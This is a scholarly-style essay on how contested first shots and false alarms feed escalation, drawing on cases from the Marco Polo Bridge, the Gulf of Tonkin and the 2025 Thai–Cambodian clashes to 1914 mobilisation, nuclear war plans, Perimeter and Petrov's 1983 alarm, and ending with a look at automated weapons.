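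The missing soldier had only lost his way and soon turned up, but the Japanese had already cited his disappearance as a reason to demand entry to the walled town of Wanping. After he was found, they wanted to search the town for the gunman instead. *Revisiting the Outbreak of the Sino-Japanese War* (Iwatani, 2023) traces the first days through Japanese military records, intercepted telegrams and foreign reports. An officer reporting by telephone at ten past midnight gave the number of shots as 18 rather than two, and said that the Chinese had fired them.

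Negotiations began almost at once. At 3:00 a.m. Qin Dechun, the mayor of Beijing and deputy commander of the Chinese 29th Army, agreed with a Japanese adviser that neither side would send more troops. Qin also said that anyone outside the bridge area was probably a bandit and that the Japanese could attack them at will. Japanese officers later used this to justify firing outside the bridge area.

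More shots rang out at around the same time, and the Japanese regimental commander, Colonel Mutaguchi, gave permission to return fire. His battalion advanced towards the river at 5:00. Half an hour later, Chinese soldiers fired to stop the advance while a joint fact-finding party was talking inside the town. The Chinese brigade commander had told his soldiers to counterattack without fail if the Japanese provoked them.

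On 8 July, the army's General Staff in Tokyo ordered the local garrison not to use force (order no. 400), to keep the incident small. At the bridge, a Japanese major walked along his own side's positions waving a white flag to stop the shooting, but some units kept firing, as did Chinese soldiers in the town and across the river.

The truces then failed for practical reasons. Both sides agreed to a withdrawal at 5:00 a.m. on 9 July, but the Chinese troops opened fire instead. Japanese officers had been unable to confirm the arrangement because their own army had cut the telephone lines and a messenger had not got through. Later that day, a Chinese security force arrived to take over the town. It was raining, and the men wore the same greatcoats as the 29th Army, so the Japanese took them for army reinforcements and a new clash began. According to Iwatani, they were in fact regular soldiers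 in disguise.

On 10 July Major-General Kawabe, the Japanese brigade commander, ordered his scouts to withdraw from a forward position to avoid further trouble. Before they could leave, about a hundred Chinese soldiers advanced on the position with mortars. Mutaguchi counterattacked on his own initiative, and Kawabe tacitly agreed. Kawabe had wanted a local settlement, but that night he told his superiors that the Chinese 29th Army could no longer be treated as a friendly force. Iwatani concludes that one divisional commander, Feng Zhi'an, was responsible for most of the Chinese attacks up to then and was acting at his own discretion. Kawabe particularly distrusted Feng's division, but he also blamed the army as a whole for the attacks.

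Local representatives signed a truce on the evening of 11 July, but their governments were already moving troops. An earlier paper, Iwatani's *From Marco Polo Bridge to Shanghai*, suggests that the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, believed Japan had planned the incident and that only a show of determination could end it peacefully. He ordered troops north on 9 July. In Tokyo, Ishiwara Kanji, the head of operations at the General Staff, wanted to avoid a war with China so that Japan could prepare for one with the Soviet Union. But troops from Japan would need two or three weeks to arrive, and Chiang's decision helped persuade Ishiwara to mobilise them. Tokyo suspended their departure when it heard of the truce.

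Chiang did not receive the details of that truce until 23 July. He also mistook Japanese supply units in Korea for mechanised troops and expected a large offensive within a week. He told his local commander, Song Zheyuan, to deploy aggressively. Song had never ordered his men to carry out the truce. After more shooting on 25 July, Tokyo lifted order no. 400, and the Japanese attacked in force on 28 July. In August Chiang sent his best troops to surround Shanghai, and the fighting there turned a regional campaign into full-scale war.

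Crowley (1963), in *A Reconsideration of the Marco Polo Bridge Incident*, points out that many historians have seen the incident as a Japanese army plot, like the staged explosion that preceded the conquest of Manchuria in 1931. Order no. 400 is strong evidence against a plot directed from Tokyo, but it does not clear every officer, because a faction in the Japanese army did want to use the incident to strike China. The Japanese side is much better documented than the Chinese side because records of the 29th Army are scarce.

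The first shots at the Marco Polo Bridge in 1937 may have been an accident, but expansionist Japanese officers used the clash as a pretext. Both governments then chose to go to war, but they had bad information and did not get the war they chose. Japan bears more of the responsibility, since its army was on Chinese soil and had spent years trying to detach the north from Chinese control. The war lasted eight years, though Japan's war minister had told the emperor that it would last a month and later said three, according to Origins' *The Marco Polo Bridge Incident (1937)*.

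### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

False reports affected real fighting at the Marco Polo Bridge, whereas the second battle reported in the Gulf of Tonkin never took place.

The best account of the intelligence is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, by Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. It starts before the destroyer *Maddox* met any torpedo boats. On the night of 30 July, South Vietnamese commandos attacked two North Vietnamese islands under a programme the Americans had helped plan. The *Maddox* was on an intelligence patrol nearby, and its crew apparently did not know about these particular raids. Washington regarded the raids and the patrol as separate operations, but Hanoi saw them as connected.

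North Vietnam also tried, too late, to stop the real attack on 2 August. At 12:03 p.m. naval headquarters in Haiphong wrote an order telling the torpedo boats "not to make war by day". The Americans did not intercept it until 2:03. Six minutes later they intercepted another message, written at 2:00, which may have been the order to attack. Hanyok suggests that the commander of the boats obeyed the message with the later time. The *Maddox* then fired three warning rounds. The Johnson administration never reported them and insisted that the North Vietnamese had fired first.

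Washington nevertheless reacted calmly. The intercepts showed the conflicting orders, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that a local commander might have acted on impulse. President Johnson sent a protest instead of ordering bombing. But he also announced that American forces would destroy any force that attacked them, and he warned in the protest of "grave consequences" if there was another attack. These threats made it harder for him to react calmly the next time.

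On 4 August an American listening post in South Vietnam intercepted an order to three North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations", and reported that an attack on the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, was imminent. In fact, the North Vietnamese navy was salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. The warning reached the destroyers before their radars showed anything, so the crews were expecting an attack when the first uncertain echoes appeared.

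Only one side took part in the escalation that followed. The destroyers turned sharply to avoid torpedoes, and on sonar the noise of the turns sounded like more torpedoes, of which the crews counted over two dozen. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds at radar echoes that came and went, while pilots overhead searched the spots they were given and found no boats. One of them, James Stockdale, later wrote that he had seen "nothing but black sea and American firepower".

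Within hours the commander at the scene, Captain Herrick, radioed that he doubted many aspects of the attack. American aircraft struck North Vietnamese naval bases on 5 August anyway. Hanyok finds it hard to imagine Johnson ordering those strikes without the intercepts, because the evidence from the ships was so confused.

The intercepts that seemed to confirm the attack were badly flawed. The main one, supposedly a North Vietnamese report on the battle, combined two unrelated messages in a single translation, and the original text has disappeared. The NSA's later summaries left out nearly 90 per cent of the relevant material, including the evidence of the salvage work. Hanyok thinks staff wanted to support the Navy's claim and passed on what fitted it, rather than conspiring to invent an attack. Some of the missing material could not have changed Johnson's mind in time, because the NSA did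 not ask its stations for all their intercepts until 7 August.

The NSA kept Hanyok's 2001 study secret until 2005. In *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, a senior NSA official, set out to refute some of Hanyok's statements but called Hanyok's case against a second attack even more convincing than earlier ones. Hanyok defended his study in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). Their dispute is therefore a poor reason to believe that the second attack happened.

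The false alarm probably affected the timing of the strikes and was not only a pretext for them. The administration had wanted a free hand in Vietnam, and by June 1964 its planners had a list of 98 possible bombing targets. Yet it did not use that list to retaliate for a real attack on 2 August. The alarm was accidental, but the administration chose to respond with strikes. The alarm seems closer to a pretext for the congressional resolution that followed, which authorised far more than a reply to one attack.

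### Thailand and Cambodia, 2025

Historians needed four decades and secret files to explain what happened in the Gulf of Tonkin on 4 August 1964. The clashes between Thailand and Cambodia are much more recent, and there is little independent evidence about who started each round.

Thailand and Cambodia share an 817-kilometre border and disagree about several stretches of it. Cambodia relies on a 1907 French colonial map that Thailand considers inaccurate. In May 2025 a Cambodian soldier died in a short exchange of fire, and each army said the other had shot first. In July, after weeks of rising tension, the two sides fought for five days with heavy weapons and again blamed each other. At least 48 people died, according to TRT World's *Thailand and Cambodia sign expanded ceasefire with Trump present at ASEAN summit*. US President Donald Trump then told both leaders to stop or risk their trade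 talks with Washington, and they agreed to a truce. In October they signed a fuller agreement that provided for observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

Landmines make it even harder to agree on who broke the peace. Mines wounded Thai soldiers in July and again in November. Thailand said Cambodian troops had laid new ones, while Cambodia denied it and pointed to mines left from its civil war. A mine can stay live for decades and has no stop condition, so it may explode long after the person who laid it has died. Both governments can agree on where and when a soldier was hurt but disagree by forty years about when the mine was laid. An investigator has to establish the mine's age to settle that dispute. Thailand suspended the October accord after the November blast without waiting for agreement.

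Fighting between Thailand and Cambodia resumed in early December and lasted 20 days, and each side accused the other of starting it. The death toll is uncertain. Dawn's *Thailand and Cambodia sign truce to halt fierce border conflict* gives at least 101 deaths, while Dawn's *Thailand, Cambodia agree to truce after weeks of clashes* gives at least 47. The lower figure is the sum of the official tallies. Cambodia reported no military deaths, although an official Facebook post showed the prime minister's wife at a funeral for soldiers.

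The defence ministers who signed the truce of 27 December agreed to keep troops where they were and warned that any reinforcement would raise tensions. They also agreed to keep direct contact between ministers and between the heads of the armed forces. Qin and the Japanese adviser had also begun with a promise to send no more troops, but they were local officials talking in the middle of the night. A day after the truce, the Thai army accused Cambodia of sending more than 250 drones towards its side, according to Népszava's *Thaiföld szerint Kambodzsa megsértette a friss tűzszüneti megállapodást*.

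ASEAN has one observer team in each country, and each government shows its team damage done by the other. In June 2026 the Thai army took observers to see alleged mine sites and rocket damage (The Nation, *Thailand opens border area to ASEAN observers near Preah Vihear*, 2026). In August Cambodia took its team to a village that it said Thai F-16s and artillery had hit in December (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Cambodia Reaffirms Support for ASEAN Observer Team During Visit to Civilian Border*, 2026). The damage shown on both visits may be real, but it is not evidence of who fired first. Analysts told Beltran (*Asean monitors*, 2026) that the observers have no power to enforce anything and may end up supporting rival propaganda.

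The observers may still be useful if they make it harder to move troops unnoticed. They were still working in November 2026, when *Observadores de Asean verifican frontera tailandesa-camboyana* (Hernández Solano, 2026) reported another border inspection.

An accident could have started the exchange in May, but it can hardly explain the weeks of air strikes and artillery fire in December, which required repeated decisions by senior commanders or ministers. They chose to keep fighting, even if each government sincerely believed that the other had started it. Public evidence is insufficient to show whether either government also used the incidents as a pretext.

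### Do wars start by accident?

None of these clashes produced what Lin-Greenberg calls an accidental war, one that policymakers never authorised. Tokyo lifted its own order against using force, Chiang chose to fight at Shanghai, and Johnson ordered the air strikes. Lin-Greenberg argues that leaders usually look for ways out of a crisis, and he cites an Iranian-backed drone attack that killed three American soldiers in January 2024 without starting a war between the United States and Iran.

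The political scientist Dan Reiter's 1995 article "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" supports part of this view. Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars since 1816, meaning wars in which a state attacks because it expects to be attacked very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. One reason such wars are rare is that striking first harms a state politically, which also makes governments want the other side to have struck first.

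Reiter's count is good evidence that Schelling's mutual fear of surprise attack seldom leads to war by itself. It is weaker evidence about disputed first shots, because a misunderstood clash can lead to a war that isn't pre-emptive. Japan did not go to war in 1937 to forestall a Chinese invasion, and the United States did not bomb North Vietnam in 1964 to avoid being bombed.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey went further than Reiter and rejected the whole idea of accidental war. In his view, the unintended part of a war is its length, its cost or the leaders' own defeat. The Japanese forecast of a one-month war fits this view well. A chapter on Taiwan published by the Hoover Institution quotes Blainey and warns that steps Washington takes to avoid provoking Beijing could make Xi Jinping more optimistic about the outcome of a war. A government that worries only about accidents may therefore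 neglect deterrence.

But a leader can authorise a war and still have been misled into it, as Eastland's cabinet would have been if it had ordered an offensive over the jammed rifle. The events of two August days in the Gulf of Tonkin come close to a test of how much a false report matters. Johnson did not retaliate after the first attack, which was real but which he thought might be one commander's mistake. Three days later he bombed North Vietnam for a second attack that had not happened. The comparison is imperfect, because a second attack would have looked more deliberate and Johnson had issued a public warning in between. Even so, the difference in his response is hard to explain without the false report.

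Forces already fighting can also make a decision before their superiors do. Kawabe authorised Mutaguchi's counterattack by silently accepting it after it had begun. To refuse, he would have had to recall troops under fire and publicly overrule a subordinate. A historian who finds his consent in the records could correctly count the attack as authorised, but this would leave out that the attack came first and that refusing would have been difficult.

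Accurate news of the truce might only have delayed war between China and Japan, not prevented it. By 12 July Chiang thought that war might be inevitable, and many members of his government thought it might be unavoidable even if China made concessions. A delay would still have mattered. At the end of July Chiang wrote in his diary that he should have bought more time to prepare and should not have let public opinion influence him.

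Armies rarely draw two unwilling governments into war, as the sceptics argue. The cases better support the narrower claim that a false report or an unauthorised attack can change which option a leader chooses, or when. Reiter's and Lin-Greenberg's evidence does not rule out this narrower claim.

### Why near misses are hard to count

The share of wars that started by accident doesn't show how likely an accidental shot is to start a war, though people often use it that way. Suppose that in one decade soldiers fire 1,000 accidental shots across tense borders. Ten of them lead to a recorded crisis, and one of those crises becomes a war. If there are 20 wars that decade, 5 per cent of them began with an accident. A researcher who studies only the recorded crises will find that 10 per cent of them led to war, but only 0.1 per cent of all the accidental shots did.

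The real numbers are unknown because most harmless shots leave no public record, whereas historians search the days before a war for every shot. The number of wars is also small. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) covers 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997, so reclassifying one war changes any percentage by more than a point.

Datasets of crises have a related selection problem. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) examined 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*. They point out that a state that starts a crisis has usually considered its opponent's visible strength first, so the crises that occur are not a random sample. Someone who fires by accident has made no such assessment, so an accident can set off a confrontation that no government would have risked on purpose, and lessons from deliberate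 challenges may not apply to it.

They found that states are more likely to respond in kind when the stakes are low, whether the other side has escalated or backed down. In a small border clash, a quick sign of restraint may therefore calm the fighting, but a burst of machine-gun fire is also more likely to draw another.

It is also unclear which incidents count as near misses. Lin-Greenberg treats the 1962 U-2 shootdown as an example of restraint, but someone else could call it a near miss. The right description depends on how close Washington came to retaliating, which a count of wars does not measure. Past leaders may also have held back because they feared an accident. If so, the low number of accidental wars is a poor reason for their successors to take the danger less seriously.

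Some incidents are recorded only by luck. Investigators studied the 2020 Korean shooting because four bullets hit the wall of an occupied post. If the bullets had passed overhead in the fog, the shooting would not have been recorded.

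## Could war plans and nuclear forces be stopped once set in motion?

War plans for whole armies and nuclear forces are also continuation rules, because one decision starts thousands of movements that planners scheduled long before. They are much harder to stop than a machine gun, which a battalion commander with a working radio can silence within a minute. A country that halts its deployment halfway may be weaker than if it had never started, so leaders who suspect a mistake still have a reason to carry on.

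### What mobilisation committed each army to in 1914

In July 1914 the European powers kept only part of their armies in uniform. To fight a major war, each had to call up its reservists and send them to a frontier by rail, on timetables that its general staff kept revising. The order to mobilise committed different powers to different things.

Russia could mobilise and then wait behind its own border for weeks. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation, but he cancelled it that evening after a telegram from his cousin, the German Kaiser. He wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary. His generals objected that they had no proper plan for this, and that improvising one would disrupt any later general mobilisation. The next day he gave in and approved general mobilisation again.

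France mobilised too, but its government kept its troops about ten kilometres back from the German frontier, partly so that no patrol could start a clash and make France look like the aggressor. Austria-Hungary had a reserve army that could go to either the Serbian or the Russian front. Its trains were already heading for Serbia when Russia mobilised, and the railway staff advised letting them arrive before sending the troops back across the empire.

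German mobilisation led straight into an attack. The General Staff planned to beat France before Russia was ready by sending most of the army through Belgium, which required capturing the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days. In 1913, the General Staff stopped updating its alternative plan for a main deployment in the east.

### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered mobilisation at about five in the afternoon on 1 August. Soon afterwards, the German ambassador in London telegraphed that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral as well, if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east.

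Moltke replied that this was impossible because nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and the attempt would produce a disorderly crowd without supplies. The Kaiser said that Moltke's uncle, who had led the Prussian army to victory over France, would have given a different answer. As a compromise, they agreed that the trains would keep running west and the army could turn east afterwards.

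The Kaiser also ordered the division at Trier not to enter Luxembourg, although Moltke refused to sign the order. A small detachment had already crossed the border and seized a railway station, and a second party had to fetch the men back. Late that night a message from King George V showed that the ambassador had misunderstood the British. The Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked, and German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

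The German army could therefore stop at the border for an evening when its commander-in-chief ordered it to, but it could not easily change direction. Moltke may have exaggerated how hard that was. After the war Hermann von Staabs, a general who had worked on the railway plans, published a detailed argument that the railways could have moved four of the seven western armies east by mid-August. But he was defending his department's reputation, and nobody ever tested his schedule.

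### Was it a war by timetable?

The name for this reading of 1914 comes from *War by Timetable* (1969), by the British historian A. J. P. Taylor. He argued that statesmen mobilised to frighten each other, then found that they could not turn back because of the railway schedules.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputes the view that leaders lost control in 1914. In a 1990 article on the meaning of mobilisation that year, he argued that they ordered general mobilisation knowing it would very probably mean war. The tsar hesitated on 29 July for that reason.

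In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Trachtenberg is astonished by how little thought the continental governments gave to the terms of a possible settlement. This counts against the view that military schedules overwhelmed diplomacy, because that view assumes serious diplomacy was under way. He adds that the danger of war itself put pressure on governments to compromise, so historians cannot treat the military moves as an outside force that interrupted the talks.

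There is also evidence that some leaders did not want to stop the escalation. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, later called the conflict "in a certain sense" a preventive war, because the army had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated but would not be able to in two years. On 6 August the French president, Raymond Poincaré, wrote that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, who both replied to Trachtenberg, blame Germany far more than he does. But Copeland, too, thinks that the order in which Germany and Russia mobilised distracts from what each state wanted.

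The timetables still mattered because they made delay a military disadvantage. Van Evera (1984) describes how, before the war, Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly, even as machine guns and barbed wire made defence stronger. A general who believed this would treat each day of negotiation as a day lost. Political leaders also did not know everything in the war plans. Bethmann seems to have learned only on 31 July that the German plan called for an immediate attack on Liège.

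Historians have mostly moved away from the idea that the First World War was an accident, according to The National Interest's *The Great War*. The article calls Barbara Tuchman's account of an accidental war, in *The Guns of August*, mistaken but of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had read the book and did not want to repeat the story it told.

### The first American nuclear plan

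The United States put its first integrated plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62), into effect in April 1961. It coordinated the bombers and missiles of all the services. In *The Creation of SIOP-62*, Burr (2004) quotes the historian David Rosenberg, who called the plan "an American Schlieffen Plan" after the notoriously inflexible German war plan.

President Kennedy heard a briefing on SIOP-62, the US plan for nuclear war, on 13 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The text survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). Planners had begun with more than 80,000 potential targets and chosen 3,729 installations, which they could cover with 1,060 aiming points. In the event of a surprise attack, the United States could immediately launch 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. With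 14 hours to prepare, it could launch 2,244 carrying 3,267 weapons.

The plan's 14 options differed in how long the forces had to prepare rather than in what the war was about. A president could hold back attacks on some or all of the Soviet allies in eastern Europe, except for attacks on their air defences. He could also order the forces to spare a category of targets, such as cities. The Joint Chiefs warned against such exceptions because they had designed the plan "for execution as a whole". Later waves of bombers depended on earlier ones to destroy the defences in their path, and any weapons held back might not survive to be used later. The Chiefs also doubted that Moscow could tell a limited attack from a total one. Once the order had gone out, they had no effective way to adapt the plan quickly to different circumstances.

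This rigidity could have brought countries that were not fighting into the war. The commandant of the Marine Corps complained that the plan did not distinguish between communist states at war with the United States and those at peace with it. Burr reports an estimate that the full force would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives another official estimate of about 214 million deaths, including 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles. Both are probably too low, because the planners counted mainly blast damage and largely ignored fire.

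### Bombers could turn back, at a price

Nobody could recall a ballistic missile after launch, but bombers flew under "positive control", which meant that crews turned back at a fixed line unless they received a second order to attack. A broken radio would therefore have ended the mission, unlike in the invented clash, where the border posts kept firing unless someone told them to stop.

Recalling the bombers would still have left the United States less ready to strike, as the White House aide Carl Kaysen worked out a week before Kennedy's briefing. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) considered a case in which the United States mistook a Soviet move for the start of an attack, launched its bombers and then realised its error. The first wave took about six hours to reach the control line. The crews would need another six hours to fly home and about eight to get ready again,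 so those aircraft would be out of action for some 14 hours after the recall. By then another 22 per cent of the full force would have taken off. The aircraft still on the ground might be no substitute, because planners had chosen their targets on the assumption that the first wave had already struck.

Kaysen concluded that once the force was in the air, leaders might refuse to accept that any alarm was false, because calling the bombers back would leave the country weak in the middle of the crisis that had caused the alarm. That risk could distort attribution by giving leaders a motive to believe the evidence for an attack.

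Kaysen asked the Air Force to study false alarms and prepare alternative targets. He also wanted a smaller plan for a surprise attack on Soviet long-range forces alone, because he doubted that any president would order SIOP-62 after losing a ground battle near Berlin. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) shows that Kennedy asked the military some of the same questions, including one about false alarms. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that flexibility was desirable but replied that forces which might not survive an attack had to be used quickly. The next plan promised more choice, but one insider later described it as "five choices for massive retaliation". Limited options did not change the overall structure until the late 1970s.

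### Launch on warning

Lemnitzer's reply also explains launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. The timeline below is approximate, and published versions differ by a few minutes at each step.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
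| 0 | The attacker's missiles leave their silos |
| 1–2 | Satellites detect the heat of the engines |
| 3–5 | Officers at the warning centre judge whether the signal is real |
| 6–10 | Aides find the president and set up a conference call |
| 10–15 | Ground radars begin to pick up the missiles |
| 10–20 | The president hears the options and decides |
| 20–25 | Staff send the order, and crews launch |
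| 30 | The first warheads land |

The president therefore has perhaps 10 minutes, and less if the first reports are confused. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive within 10 to 15 minutes, which could leave no time.

A president can decline to launch on warning and wait, but the option expires. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, leaders could learn from the number of chances there had been for a mistake. A president with ten minutes to decide can learn only from what the sensors add in that time, and cannot recall the missiles if the sensors turn out to be wrong.

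Leaders whose missiles cannot survive an attack are under more pressure to decide early whether to launch. A country with submarines hidden at sea can absorb an attack and still retaliate, so it gains less from launching on warning. But this reassures its leaders only if they believe somebody would be alive and able to send the submarines an order.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet engineers built Perimeter to deal with that problem. It went into service in 1985, and Western readers learned of it in the 1990s, chiefly through the American analyst Bruce Blair. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, gives the fullest account, much of it based on the memories of former Soviet officers and designers he interviewed.

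According to these accounts, Perimeter is normally dormant. In a crisis, the Soviet leadership or the General Staff could activate it, which amounted to giving provisional permission to launch. Sensors then checked for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected these signs and communication links to the General Staff had failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. If those officers gave the order, special rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch commands to the surviving missiles.

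People thus had a role at the beginning and at the end. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version, decades before governments began to exchange pledges of human control over nuclear weapons. How free the last officers would have been is much less clear. They would have been underground, out of contact with their superiors, and their instructions told them what the three conditions meant. An officer might have refused, but nobody knows how likely that was.

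Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Soviet nuclear communications, argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death could wait to see whether an alarm was real. This reasoning is sound for the Soviet side, but Perimeter did nothing to deter the Americans because Moscow kept it secret. Its sensors also could not determine who had caused an explosion or whether anyone had ordered it, so whoever had activated the system mostly had to make that judgment. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but its present design is not public.

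### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, someone fed data from a training exercise into the live warning computer. Screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD), the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber force showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard.

Officers discovered the error within minutes by checking the satellites and radars directly and finding no sign of an attack. The check worked because the sensors did not depend on the failed computer. The command centres had agreed only because they were all reading the same false data. NORAD moved its testing to a separate site, but the next June a faulty chip produced new false alarms. This time the number of missiles on the displays kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors again showed no attack.

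The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite had registered as the heat of rocket engines.

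Petrov later said he had judged the alarm false because five missiles seemed far too few for an American first strike, he did not trust the new satellites, and the ground radars had found nothing. He also admitted that he had been unsure. The radars were the strongest check because they worked on a different principle from the satellites, but they could confirm his judgement only after several minutes. His argument about numbers was good in 1983 but would fail against an enemy who had chosen a small attack.

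Petrov's job was to report, and others would have had to decide whether to launch, although people sometimes describe him as the man who refused to. In both alarms, the first step of attribution, establishing what had happened, went wrong, but somebody corrected the mistake before a head of government had to act on it. The two cases are good evidence that independent sensors and sceptical officers can stop a false alarm, but they don't show what a president or general secretary would have done with a confirmed warning and ten minutes to respond.

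### Four accounts of the pressure to continue

Four American scholars gave different reasons why a nuclear force might be hard to stop. Paul Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), considered both sides' warning systems together. Because each side watches the other closely, when one raises its alert level the other does the same, and each step looks like a preparation for war. Bracken compared this with the mobilisations of 1914. An alert also loosens the safeguards that stop commanders from firing in peacetime. He saw the president's command more as a safety catch on many other triggers than as a trigger itself, and an enemy could release that catch by destroying Washington.

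Blair, who had served as a missile launch officer, focused on how easily an attack could destroy the chain of command. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), he argued that neither superpower could count on organising retaliation after a first strike. Both therefore came to depend on launching quickly, whatever their leaders said in public about waiting. He proposed taking missiles off alert so that nobody could fire them within minutes.

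Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested two theories of accidents against the American record. One held that careful organisations can run dangerous technology almost without failure. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, held that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Sagan expected the first theory to do well but found more support for the second.

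One of his cases resembles the 1979 alarm, in which exercise data got into the live system. During the Cuban missile crisis the Americans had hastily turned some radars to face south. On 28 October 1962 operators at one of them reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned that the report was false when the expected time of impact passed without an explosion.

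Sagan also showed how a safeguard can create a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling over its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could tell whether an attack or a broken cable was the cause if the base lost contact. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs aboard. If a bomb had gone off and destroyed the radar, the accident would have looked much like an attack.

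The pressure Posen described, to use nuclear weapons before a conventional war destroys them, could build quickly. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines and believes it needs at least four to deter a nuclear attack. The enemy's navy is hunting the ordinary submarines that threaten its supply ships, and it cannot always tell the two kinds apart. If it sinks one missile submarine every two days, the country has four left after twelve days, even though the enemy never set out to destroy its nuclear force. Attacks on the country's radars and communications would also leave its leaders less able to find out what the enemy intended.

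The four accounts imply different remedies: restraint in raising alerts (Bracken), missiles that take longer to launch (Blair), fewer dangerous interactions (Sagan) and limits on a government's own conventional operations (Posen). None of the four scholars could test a theory of nuclear escalation against a nuclear war. The near misses Sagan studied ended safely, so supporters of the more optimistic theory can claim them as successes.

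Legro (1994) had more evidence to work with in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*. Britain and Germany began that war wanting to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. Accidents occurred in all three areas, but only the limit on gas held. Legro argues that armed forces exploit an accident when the weapon suits their idea of how to fight. When it does not, they play the accident down, sometimes regardless of the evidence. On this view, a tightly coupled force need not escalate if its officers dislike the weapon in question.

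### Leaders who keep control may still escalate

The political scientists Pauly and McDermott think most of this literature leaves out the decision-maker. They begin with Schelling's picture of two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by dancing on loose gravel, because a slip would kill both. Schelling concluded that such threats work only if the outcome is partly outside the leaders' control.

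Pauly and McDermott reply that a climber who slips usually lands on a ledge and can choose what to do next. Even if a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, a nuclear war does not begin until a leader orders a response. This is a serious objection to any account in which one malfunction leads automatically to war. But it is less reassuring than it might seem, because the leader may be frightened, humiliated or set on revenge.

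They identify two biases that matter after an accident. Leaders tend to overrate their control of events, so they run risks they should avoid. They also tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, so a shot fired by a disobedient officer looks like one ordered from the top. A government with that bias will get the third question of attribution wrong even if it gets the first two right.

The argument fits 1914 better than Taylor's does, since the tsar and the Kaiser each halted part of his country's war plan and then let it resume. However, it is a theory supported by examples, with no measure of how often emotion changed a decision. It also applies best when leaders have time. A president with ten minutes still has a choice in the theory's sense, but the people who designed the warning system and wrote the list of options have already narrowed that choice.

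Pauly and McDermott accept that delegation can remove the leader's choice altogether. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters that took off in response carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles, as standard alert procedures required. If a pilot had fired one, Kennedy and Khrushchev could still have decided what to do next, but only after a nuclear explosion that neither had ordered.

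## What changes when machines apply the rule for returning fire?

The American fighter pilots of 1962 would still have had to decide to fire their nuclear missiles. A weapon that applies a continuation rule by itself removes that last decision. The sergeant at the Westland post followed his orders, but he could have hesitated or wondered about a jammed rifle. Software returns fire whenever its sensors report the triggering event, unless someone programmed it to check for something else first.

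Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones. Automatic weapons, such as the guns that protect warships from missiles, repeat set actions within narrow limits and fire at objects with nobody inside. Autonomous weapons would search for targets over long periods in open, changing surroundings, and might attack vehicles or people. The two categories overlap because some existing defences aim at the source of incoming fire, as the sergeant did.

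### One false detection

A flash war is a hypothetical rapid escalation in which automated forces react to one another. The idea is closely associated with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) examines how weapons that choose their own targets might cause catastrophic accidents. Altmann and Sauer argue that such weapons would spread easily, start an arms race and make crises less stable. RAND's commentary *The risks of autonomous weapons systems for crisis* (2020) predicts similar trouble between the United States and Russia.

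Suppose Eastland and Westland replace their river posts with lines of automatic guns. Each gun returns fire at once and stops after ten seconds without incoming fire. It also alerts the guns on either side, which start firing five seconds later and alert their own neighbours.

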